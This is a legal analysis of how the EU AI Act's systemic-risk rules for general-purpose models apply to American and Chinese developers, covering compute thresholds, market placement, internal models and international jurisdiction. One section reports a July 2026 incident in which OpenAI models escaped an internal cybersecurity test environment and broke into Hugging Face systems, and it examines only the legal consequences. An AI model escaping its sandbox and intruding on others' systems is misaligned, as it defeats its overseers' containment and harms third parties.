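# How EU systemic-risk rules reach AI developers outside Europe

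## What the EU classifies as a model with systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the models inside those products and sets extra duties for a small class of them, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models). American and Chinese companies make nearly all of these. The Act still applies to those companies if they place a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises them through its AI Office.

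The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk because of how capable it is or how widely it has spread, whatever its customers do with it. This category is separate from the Act's "high-risk AI systems", which are classified by their use, such as in hiring or medical devices. The two categories have always had different timetables, and the gap widened in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law nicknamed the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The regulation did not change the classification rules for models or the duties that follow from them, and its only change to Chapter V concerns codes of practice. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the resulting text.

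### Definitions

According to the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

Because "significant generality" is hard to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test based on training compute, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. According to the Commission's published answers about the guidelines, exceptions include models above the threshold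 that lack generality and models below it that have enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The EU defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model qualifies by being near the front of the field, without anyone first having to show that it can do a particular dangerous thing.

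### The first route: capabilities, presumed from compute

Article 51(1)(a) classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. That evaluation is usually unnecessary because Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model.

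A common rule of thumb is that training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Training on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 10^25 for one with 100 billion. A developer can also calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed that each chip sustains. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

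The guidelines accept estimates of both kinds if they are accurate to within 30% and the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name) documents its assumptions. The total also depends partly on conventions about what to count, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI [general-purpose AI] Models* (2025) lists the main ones. Compute for generating synthetic training data counts, even if the developer later discards the data, and so does the compute used to train an earlier model whose weights the new one starts from. Failed experiments, testing and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers, do not count. These conventions matter mainly for models close to the threshold, where the permitted error can also affect the outcome. For example, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 can be within that error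 even if the true figure is above 10^25.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between them changes. As chips become cheaper, models well behind the most advanced ones will exceed a fixed threshold, while better training methods may let a developer match the best models and stay below it. The Commission's in-house research centre, the JRC (2025), assembled a pool of outside experts to advise the Commission, and one of their six reports covers compute thresholds. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The 2026 regulation preserved this power, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the Council. At the end of July 2026, the threshold in the text was still 10^25.

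A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company planning a large enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. The notification contains the compute estimate and the method used to produce it.

This arrangement leaves the first calculation to the company that the rule will bind. In the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects more broadly that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" and "safe" mean, and that the AI Office cannot easily compare those criteria. The objection seems stronger for safety testing, where a company decides what counts as a conclusive result and when to stop, than for classification. An outsider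 such as the AI Office could check an operation count, but only with the training records.

A provider may also contest the classification by arguing, with its notification, that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider bears the burden of proof. Suitable evidence includes benchmark results and scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting performance from model size, data and compute. In practice, the most direct argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models despite the compute used to train it.

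A provider that files such arguments must still meet its duties during the review, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes. If the European Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, it treats the provider as bound from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A provider whose arguments were accepted must notify the Commission again if the information it gave was incomplete or incorrect, or if the facts have since materially changed.

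Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely face systemic-risk duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company then takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

### The second route: designation by the Commission

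The Commission can designate a particular model as one with systemic risk. Article 51(1)(b) allows this if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those under the first route. Because the test includes impact, a model could qualify through its spread in the European market as well as through its performance.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. A qualified alert, for this purpose, is a reasoned notice that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. It does not oblige the Commission to designate. In both cases the Commission decides on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

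- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
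- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a minimum score, so the Commission has wide discretion. It will probably use this power mainly to designate capable models trained with less compute than the threshold. For example, training a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb. That is roughly a third of the threshold, so the presumption would not apply. If the model performed as well as the leading models, its provider would in principle still have to notify the Commission under the general capability test. But a provider that disagreed about its model's performance could stay silent, and the Commission would then need to designate the model.

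As a backup to the first route, Article 52(1) also lets the Commission designate a model above the threshold when it learns that the provider failed to notify the Commission of it.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under the Annex XIII criteria. The request must come at least six months after the designation decision and give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to reopen the case. If it maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

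Commentators often use "designation" for both routes. The summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu, for example, lists the automatic presumption as one of two "designation pathways". Strictly, the word fits only the Commission's decisions. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations needs no decision, because the law imposes the duties on its provider automatically. Nobody appears to have published a count of models by route, but the presumption should cover most of them, since leading developers generally train with very large amounts of compute.

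As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have published no designation decision, and there is no public sign of a qualified alert. The scientific panel is still new. It met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An unpublished decision remains possible, because the Commission does not seem to have stated officially that it has designated no model.

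Article 52(6), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, with protection for trade secrets. No list appears to be public, so outsiders must work out which models qualify from compute estimates and company disclosures. The AI Office evidently has its own working view of which models qualify. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that when the office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their special duties. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office, so it has a direct view of the requests but also a commercial interest in the subject.

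### The duties that follow

Classification adds a second layer of duties to the one that Article 53 imposes on every provider of a general-purpose model. The first layer is mostly paperwork:

- technical documentation on matters such as architecture, training, data, compute and energy use, for the AI Office on request;
- information for companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand its capabilities and limits;
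- a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- a public summary of the training content.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the public summary. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that lets anyone download such a model has the same duties as one that keeps its weights secret.

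Article 55 adds a second layer of duties on the model's behaviour and security. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how much remaining risk is acceptable.

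### The Code of Practice

The 2025 Code of Practice supplies some of that detail. It is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they meet their duties. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is only for the few with systemic-risk models.

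Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, gives an idea of the level of detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), describe the allocation in a written safety framework, and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published a separate report on how to interpret this one commitment, which suggests that signatories still have a good deal to work out for themselves.

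Signing a code of practice does not establish that a company complies. Under the recitals of the 2026 regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard, a formal technical norm from Europe's standards bodies, would create that presumption for the duties it covers. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act and give it general validity across the Union. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

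A company that signs the Code has a recognised way to demonstrate compliance and may receive lower fines. A company that does not sign has the same duties, but it must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code measure by measure. It should also expect closer scrutiny.

### Timetable

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in stages, and the 2026 regulation did not change any of the dates. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, also concludes that the amendments do not suspend or defer these duties.

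| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models, including notification and the systemic-risk duties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

In the first year, the duties were legally binding, but the Commission could not yet punish breaches. The AI Office offered to work with signatories of the Code and to treat incomplete implementation as good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

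The 2027 deadline depends on when a model reached the EU market, regardless of its size. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" data if doing so is technically or economically infeasible and they explain why in their documentation. Leading developers replace their best models within months, so the extra time mostly benefits providers of models that are no longer among the most advanced.

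## When a foreign model counts as placed on the EU market

An American or Chinese company comes under Chapter V when it places a very capable model on the EU market, not merely by training one. The notification duty, the systemic-risk duties and the Commission's enforcement powers all depend on market placement, so its definition largely determines how far the rules extend outside Europe.

Lawmakers took the definition of "placing on the market" from EU product-safety law, which deals mostly with physical goods. The definition is fairly easy to apply to a model on open sale but much harder to apply to one the developer keeps in-house, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers such models.

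### The definition

Article 2(1)(a) of the Act binds any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that has someone else develop a model and markets it under its own name is also a provider under Article 3(3).

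There is no minimum number of users or sales, so a single European customer is enough for a model to count as placed on the EU market. The figure of 10,000 business users in Annex XIII matters when the Commission considers designating a model as having systemic risk.

"Supply" covers more than handing over a copy of a model. Recital 97 (available on artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, mentions software libraries, direct downloads, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add cloud services, installation on a customer's own machines, web chatbots, mobile apps and some internal uses. A company that offers Europeans only a finished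 chatbot has therefore placed the model inside it on the market.

The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of "commercial activity". Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the handbook uses the phrase for any supply in a business-related context. Non-profit organisations can also qualify, depending on how regularly they supply the product, its characteristics and their intentions. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers almost certainly meets this condition, but a university group that publishes one model alongside a paper might not.

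Whether a model is being made available for the "first" time depends on what counts as the same model. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, the main round of training on a large body of data that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run is still the same model. An upgraded version with a new name therefore needs no new placement, because the duties already cover it. By the same reasoning, the duties also appear to cover versions that the provider never releases.

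AI systems can also come under the Act by being put into service. Under Article 3(11), this happens when a provider supplies a system for first use to a deployer (the organisation that will use it) or for the provider's own use in the Union. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service for systems but not for models, and much of the dispute over internal models comes from that omission.

### Output used in Europe

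Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside Europe "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that the Act covers both systems and general-purpose models whose outputs people use in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) does not support this for models, because it names only AI systems.

Suppose a law firm in Chicago drafts a contract with a model that is unavailable in Europe and emails the contract to a client in Madrid. If the output rule covered models, the developer would owe the Chapter V duties because of something its customer did, and no developer could stay outside the Act by refusing to sell in Europe. As written, the rule can cover the law firm and the maker of the drafting software, but not the model's developer. Most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones.

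Recital 97 does not bring the developer in the Chicago example under the model rules. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and then makes that system available or puts it into service. But Article 2(1)(a) requires placement in the Union, and nobody in the example has offered the system or put it into service there. The guidelines' nine examples of market placement also do not include the use of output in Europe. A developer can therefore serve customers elsewhere without taking on model duties each time those customers' work reaches Europe.

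### Research, testing and the start of the duties

The Act exempts some research in two places. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model until it is placed on the market or put into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception for research and prototyping before release.

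Article 2(6) permanently exempts models and systems whose "sole purpose", both in development and in use, is scientific research and development. This exemption is narrow. A general-purpose model that a company uses both for experiments and for writing its software would not qualify, because research is not its only purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until deployment.

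The Act does not define either kind of research. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar line. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up or improving production. By analogy, the exemption would cover small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault, but not a system that a company uses to improve its training methods. Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. Some pure science, such as the particle collider at CERN, is enormous, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work.

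Few developers of systemic-risk models will be able to rely on Article 2(6). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. A company that spends that much will usually have some commercial purpose.

Article 2(8) excludes development before release from the Act, which is hard to reconcile with Chapter V. Under that chapter, providers must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission considers to start with pre-training. Their duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training ends.

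The European Commission says that some duties concern the development of models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". It cites notification, the documentation of training and testing, and Article 55(1)(b), which expressly mentions risks that stem from development.

Suppose two American companies begin identical training runs in January, each planning to use 3 × 10^25 operations. The first intends to release its model in Europe in September. On the Commission's reading, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, and it must assess risks during training. The second intends to sell only in the United States and has no duties under Chapter V. If it decides in September to release in Europe too, it must notify the Commission and assemble the documentation before launch. The two companies' duties can therefore differ for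 months before release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

This reading is workable, but Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and in January neither company has done so. The early duties therefore depend on an intention that the company can revise. If the first company skipped notification and cancelled its European launch in August, the Commission might struggle to prove a breach. However, Article 52(1) requires notification once it "becomes known" that a model will meet the condition, and this wording would have little effect if the duty could begin only at release. A court would probably try to preserve the early duty for models that do reach Europe.

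### An American model sold through an API

The easiest case is a developer in San Francisco that keeps its model on servers in the United States and sells API access to companies in Germany. Recital 97 and the guidelines both list APIs as a way to place a model on the market, so the developer does this when it first opens access to European customers. It doesn't matter that the weights never enter Europe, because the developer supplies the model for use there.

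If a German customer builds the model into a product, the developer remains the model's provider, but the customer may become the provider of the resulting AI system, with separate duties. If the customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose) through the API, the European Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding who made the modification. The developer controls them in this example, so the Commission would probably treat the developer as having made the modification.

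A private trial for a few European companies would probably also count, because the developer would be supplying the model in a business context, and it doesn't matter whether the companies pay.

The position is less clear if the developer blocks European accounts but some Europeans get around the block. The guidelines do not discuss this situation, but Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, treats products on sale online as available on the EU market if the offer targets users there. By that standard, a developer that makes a genuine effort to keep Europeans out has not placed its model on the market.

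### Chinese open weights in a public repository

Under the guidelines, a developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the model to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market". A company in Beijing does this when it first uploads a model's weights to Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of AI models, even if the download is free and the company has no office, contract or customer in Europe.

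According to the European Commission, if one company develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another company hosts, the developer is the provider. Hugging Face therefore does not take on Chapter V duties for the many models that others upload to it.

The rule is less certain if the developer publishes the weights only on a Chinese site and someone unconnected to it copies them to an international repository. The person who copied the weights doesn't fit the definition of a provider because they did not develop the model, and the developer did not offer it in Europe. None of the Commission's examples covers this situation, although it could easily arise because an open licence lets others redistribute the weights.

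Open release also limits what the duties can achieve, because a developer can correct or withdraw a model it offers through an API but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The European Commission accepts that measures under Article 55 may be harder to carry out after an open release, so providers of systemic-risk models may need to assess and reduce the risks beforehand. A developer in Beijing may therefore have to do this work before it has any European users.

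A European firm that downloads and adapts the weights rarely uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the level above which it would become a provider. However, many developers do not publish their training compute. If the firm cannot find or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model this is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

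### A licence that excludes the EU

A developer outside Europe may supply a model to another non-European company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the product does, and the developer is normally its provider, even if the developer itself has had no dealings with Europe. For example, a laboratory in Shenzhen could take on Chapter V duties because a Korean customer launched an app built on the laboratory's model in France.

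The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model on the Union market, including its integration into systems that others intend to sell or put into service there. Some developers have written such exclusions into their licences. If a company ignores the exclusion and puts the model into a product for Europe, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The same rule applies to a European firm that builds the model into a system for its own use in the Union.

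The guidelines do not specify what form the exclusion must take. A licence term that names the EU would presumably be clear enough, but a general instruction to obey local law probably would not. A developer that excluded the EU in its licence but sold API access to Europeans could hardly call the exclusion unequivocal. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says only that a developer with a clear exclusion "may not be considered the model provider".

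A downstream firm that becomes the provider because of an exclusion clause must document how someone else trained the model, publish a summary of training data it has never seen and adopt a copyright policy. If the model has systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and protect it against cyberattack. When a firm becomes a provider by modifying a model, its documentation duties are limited to the modification, but the guidelines set no such limit for exclusion clauses. Without the developer's help, the firm probably could not comply, so in practice the clause works much like a ban on using the model in European products.

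This transfer of responsibility fits the Act's wording poorly. Under Article 3(3), a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and the downstream firm has done neither. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model in use in the Union to comply with the Act, and for that someone must be responsible. The Court of Justice could accept that purpose or hold that the guidelines go beyond the definition. Until it rules, a European firm that uses such a model bears the legal risk and may also be breaching the model's licence.

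An exclusion also disqualifies the developer from the open-source exemptions. To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain and use the model, and the European Commission rules out unfair discrimination by country of origin. This matters little for systemic-risk models, which do not benefit from the exemptions.

### An internal model behind services sold in Europe

In the fourth case, a US company never gives outsiders access to its model. Its staff use the model to translate technical manuals, and the company sells the translations to European manufacturers. The customers may not know that the model exists.

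The guidelines' last example of market placement is a model that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to something the company supplies to others or affects the rights of people in the Union. A translation company meets the first condition if it could not offer its service without the model. A company that used an unreleased model to reject job applicants in Dublin might meet the second.

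Recital 97 exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission infers that internal uses outside this exemption count as placing the model on the market. A company might object that an exemption cannot create a duty, especially if it appears only in a recital. Under the case law of the EU Court of Justice, recitals can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Without the Commission's reading, though, a company could sell Europeans almost everything a model produces and avoid the model duties by having an employee pass on the results.

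Neither the Act nor the guidelines define "essential". A model that produces the whole service clearly qualifies, and one that summarises the company's internal meetings does not. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is a harder case. If the company sells the smaller model in Europe and keeps the larger one in-house, the larger model is arguably essential to the product. This could matter because, under the guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. The more capable model would then come under the Act only if its internal use amounted to market placement.

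According to recital 97, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its earlier questions and answers, the European Commission used this sentence to add a third condition to the internal-use exemption, that the model must not have systemic risk. On that view, no internal use of a systemic-risk model would be exempt once the model was part of a system in service, whether or not the internal process was essential. The later guidelines do not repeat the condition in their list of examples, so it is somewhat unclear whether the Commission still relies on it.

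### An internal research model that causes harm

There is now a real example of the last case. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' cybersecurity skills, the models escaped the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and informed the AI Office. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

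The application of Chapter V depends on whether OpenAI had placed the research model on the EU market even though no customer could use it. Hugging Face has offices in Paris and New York, but the location of the damage does not decide this, because causing harm in Europe does not count as placing a model on the market there.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. Andrš considers the question especially important because AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research. If AI systems come to create their successors with little human involvement, much of that work will involve models used only inside the company.

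Pistillo, writing before the incident, sets out several ways to reach the same conclusion. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company's supply of a model to its own staff for business use. Pistillo acknowledges that this reading would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", even though the Act defines them separately.

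He finds another argument more persuasive. Companies rarely use a bare model internally. They connect it to tools, an interface and other software, and the combination is an AI system. The European Commission says on its help pages for the Act that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system. A company that supplies such a system for its own use in the Union puts it into service. Under recital 97, a model inside its developer's own system counts as placed on the market once the system is put into service.

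This argument applies only if the company's own use takes place "in the Union", and it is unclear how courts will interpret those words. The condition seems met if engineers in a Paris or Dublin office use an internal coding agent, but probably not if an American team runs a test on American servers.

Pistillo also points out that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act could then cover a company's internal use of a narrow, less capable system but not its most powerful models. This is a reasonable argument about the Act's purpose, but lawmakers gave models a separate and in some ways lighter set of rules, so the difference may be deliberate.

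The opposing reading relies on the Act's text. Article 2(1)(a) applies to models only when a provider places them on the market. Article 2(8) exempts testing before that point, and an internal cybersecurity evaluation is a clear example of testing. The exception for real-world testing is unlikely to help the Commission, since OpenAI meant to confine the test to a closed environment. The Act also has no explicit rule on internal use like the one in California's Senate Bill 53, which, as Pistillo notes, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models.

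Even Pistillo's broad reading leaves room for this exemption, because he interprets Article 2(8) as covering the period before a model is deployed, whether internally or externally. On his reading, a company is exempt while it is only studying a model, until its staff start using the model as a working tool. The July incident began in an evaluation, so it is a weaker test of his argument than an accident during ordinary internal use would have been. The exemption might not apply if OpenAI's European staff were already using the same model for their work.

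The guidelines suggest another way an unreleased model could count as placed on the EU market, regardless of how the provider uses it internally. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so an unreleased research version may legally be the same model as a product already on sale in Europe. If so, the Article 2(8) exemption has ended, and the duties to assess risks and report serious incidents extend to the research version. The description "internal-only" does not settle whether OpenAI's model was such a version, so its training history may matter more than who had access to it.

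Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the July incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. This suggests that the treatment of internal models depends on the facts of each case rather than on a general rule. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but this does not resolve the legal question, since a company with other models on the European market has good reasons to cooperate even if the law does not require it.

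The better reading of the text is that the exemption applies to a model that came from its own pre-training run, that its developer was only testing and that nobody in Europe used. The argument that the rules cover the model is much stronger if it shares a pre-training run with a released product, or if European staff use it in their work. The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of these situations.

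If the Act does not apply, an injured company must rely on other law, such as national rules on compensation. The guidelines concern only the AI Act and do not address liability. The EU has no dedicated AI liability law because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the recent incidents have intensified the debate over who should be responsible for harm during testing, and that some European politicians are again calling for liability legislation.

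## What international law allows a regulator to do abroad

The AI Act's definition of market placement determines which developers the EU intends to bind, but its right to bind them depends on international law. The word "extraterritorial" tends to confuse this question because lawyers use it for making rules about conduct in another country, for enforcing rules there, and for attaching conditions about foreign conduct to a sale at home. International law is much stricter about enforcement than about the other two.

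### Making rules and enforcing them

A state has prescriptive jurisdiction over conduct if it may make rules about that conduct, and enforcement jurisdiction if it may compel people to obey the rules. The encyclopedia entry *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) traces the limits of both to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. Turkey had put a French national on trial after a French ship and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas and Turkish nationals died. The Permanent Court of International Justice found for Turkey by its president's casting vote.

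The judgment bars a state from exercising its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless a specific rule, such as a treaty, permits it. The judgment gives states much more freedom to make rules about events abroad. Taken literally, it allows any such rule that international law does not forbid, but Kamminga finds that states do not act as if they had that much freedom. In practice, a state needs a sufficient connection to what it regulates.

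Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional grounds for the "genuine connection" a state needs to what it regulates. A state may regulate what happens on its territory, what has substantial effects there, what its own nationals do, and some conduct that harms its nationals. It may also act against threats to its security, and any state may punish a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide. Several states often have a genuine connection to the same conduct, and customary international law has no rule about whose law then prevails.

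The EU exercises powers transferred by its member states, and its courts apply the same principles to it even though it is not a state. It may therefore require a laboratory in San Francisco to test a model in a certain way if there is a sufficient connection to the EU. Its officials may not enter the laboratory to run the tests or seize the servers without American consent, and collecting a fine from assets in California would raise the same difficulty.

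### A sale in Europe and duties in California

The legal scholar Joanne Scott uses the term "territorial extension" for laws that apply because of a link to the regulator's territory but also govern conduct abroad. Ryngaert (2015), in *Whither Territoriality*, gives the EU's Timber Regulation as an example. A company that places timber on the EU market must check that loggers harvested it legally, even if the forest is in the tropics.

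The systemic-risk rules work in the same way. A developer in California or Hangzhou comes under them by placing a model on the EU market, and does most of the resulting work at home. Some of this is ordinary product regulation. Evaluating a model before Europeans use it is much like testing toys in a foreign factory before exporting them. Other duties extend further into the company, to risks during development and the security of its physical infrastructure, which can affect who may enter a data centre in Oregon.

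It is debatable whether laws of this type count as territorial. According to Scott's *The new EU “extraterritoriality”*, which deals mainly with financial regulation, it is unclear whether EU laws that use new kinds of triggers to reach foreign conduct fit the territorial principle. Scott also notes that such laws usually include "safety valves" against overreach. In finance, for instance, the EU can sometimes accept compliance with equivalent foreign rules. Chapter V of the AI Act does not appear to have a comparable provision, so a developer that complies with a similar California law must still comply with the European one.

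EU judges are unlikely to fill that gap by reading the Act narrowly. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only at home unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* quotes Scott, who concludes that EU law has no such presumption against territorial extension. Scott relies on *Zuchtvieh*, a case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied EU animal-welfare rules to the non-European part of a cattle transport that started in Germany.

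### The effects doctrine: Gencor and Intel

Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate foreign conduct because of its consequences at home. American courts developed the doctrine in a 1945 competition case about aluminium. The EU courts adopted it later, also in competition cases.

The Court of First Instance was the first EU court to endorse it, in *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1999). Gencor, a South African company, and Lonrho, an English one, planned to combine their platinum businesses, which mined and refined the metal in South Africa. The South African competition authority had no objection, but the European Commission prohibited the merger in 1996 because it would have left the world market with two dominant suppliers. Gencor argued that the merger concerned South African industry and that western Europe accounted for only about a fifth of world demand,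 compared with about half for Japan.

The court ruled for the Commission. It held that the EU's merger regulation applied because each company had sales of more than 250 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) in the Community, and that the regulation gave more weight to sales than to the place of production. It then held that international law allows the EU to apply its merger rules when it is foreseeable that a merger will have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community. The court found all three elements:

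- **Immediate.** The duopoly would have emerged only in the medium term, once Russian stocks of platinum ran out. But the merger itself would have changed the market's structure at once and made later abuses "economically rational".
- **Substantial.** The European share of sales was large enough, and it did not matter that the merger would affect other regions more.
- **Foreseeable.** A duopoly in a world market would predictably restrict competition in Europe, which was part of that market.

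Gencor also argued that the EU was interfering in South Africa's affairs. The Court of First Instance saw no conflict, because South Africa had allowed the merger but not required it, and the companies could obey both authorities by not merging. Ryngaert, in a commentary for ORIL, a collection of reports on international-law cases, considers this too narrow because South Africa had made an economic policy choice and the Commission's decision left it less room to make such choices.

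In the same case, the Commission argued that the companies had accepted its jurisdiction by notifying it of the merger. The court disagreed because the companies faced heavy penalties if they did not notify. By the same reasoning, a developer that tells the AI Office about a model could still dispute the EU's jurisdiction.

The CJEU first endorsed the effects test in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel, an American chipmaker, €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates if they bought nearly all their processors from it, and for paying them to delay or cancel products with chips from its rival AMD. Part of the case concerned agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese company, on processors to be delivered in China. Intel argued that the EU had no jurisdiction over those agreements and that their effects in Europe were negligible.

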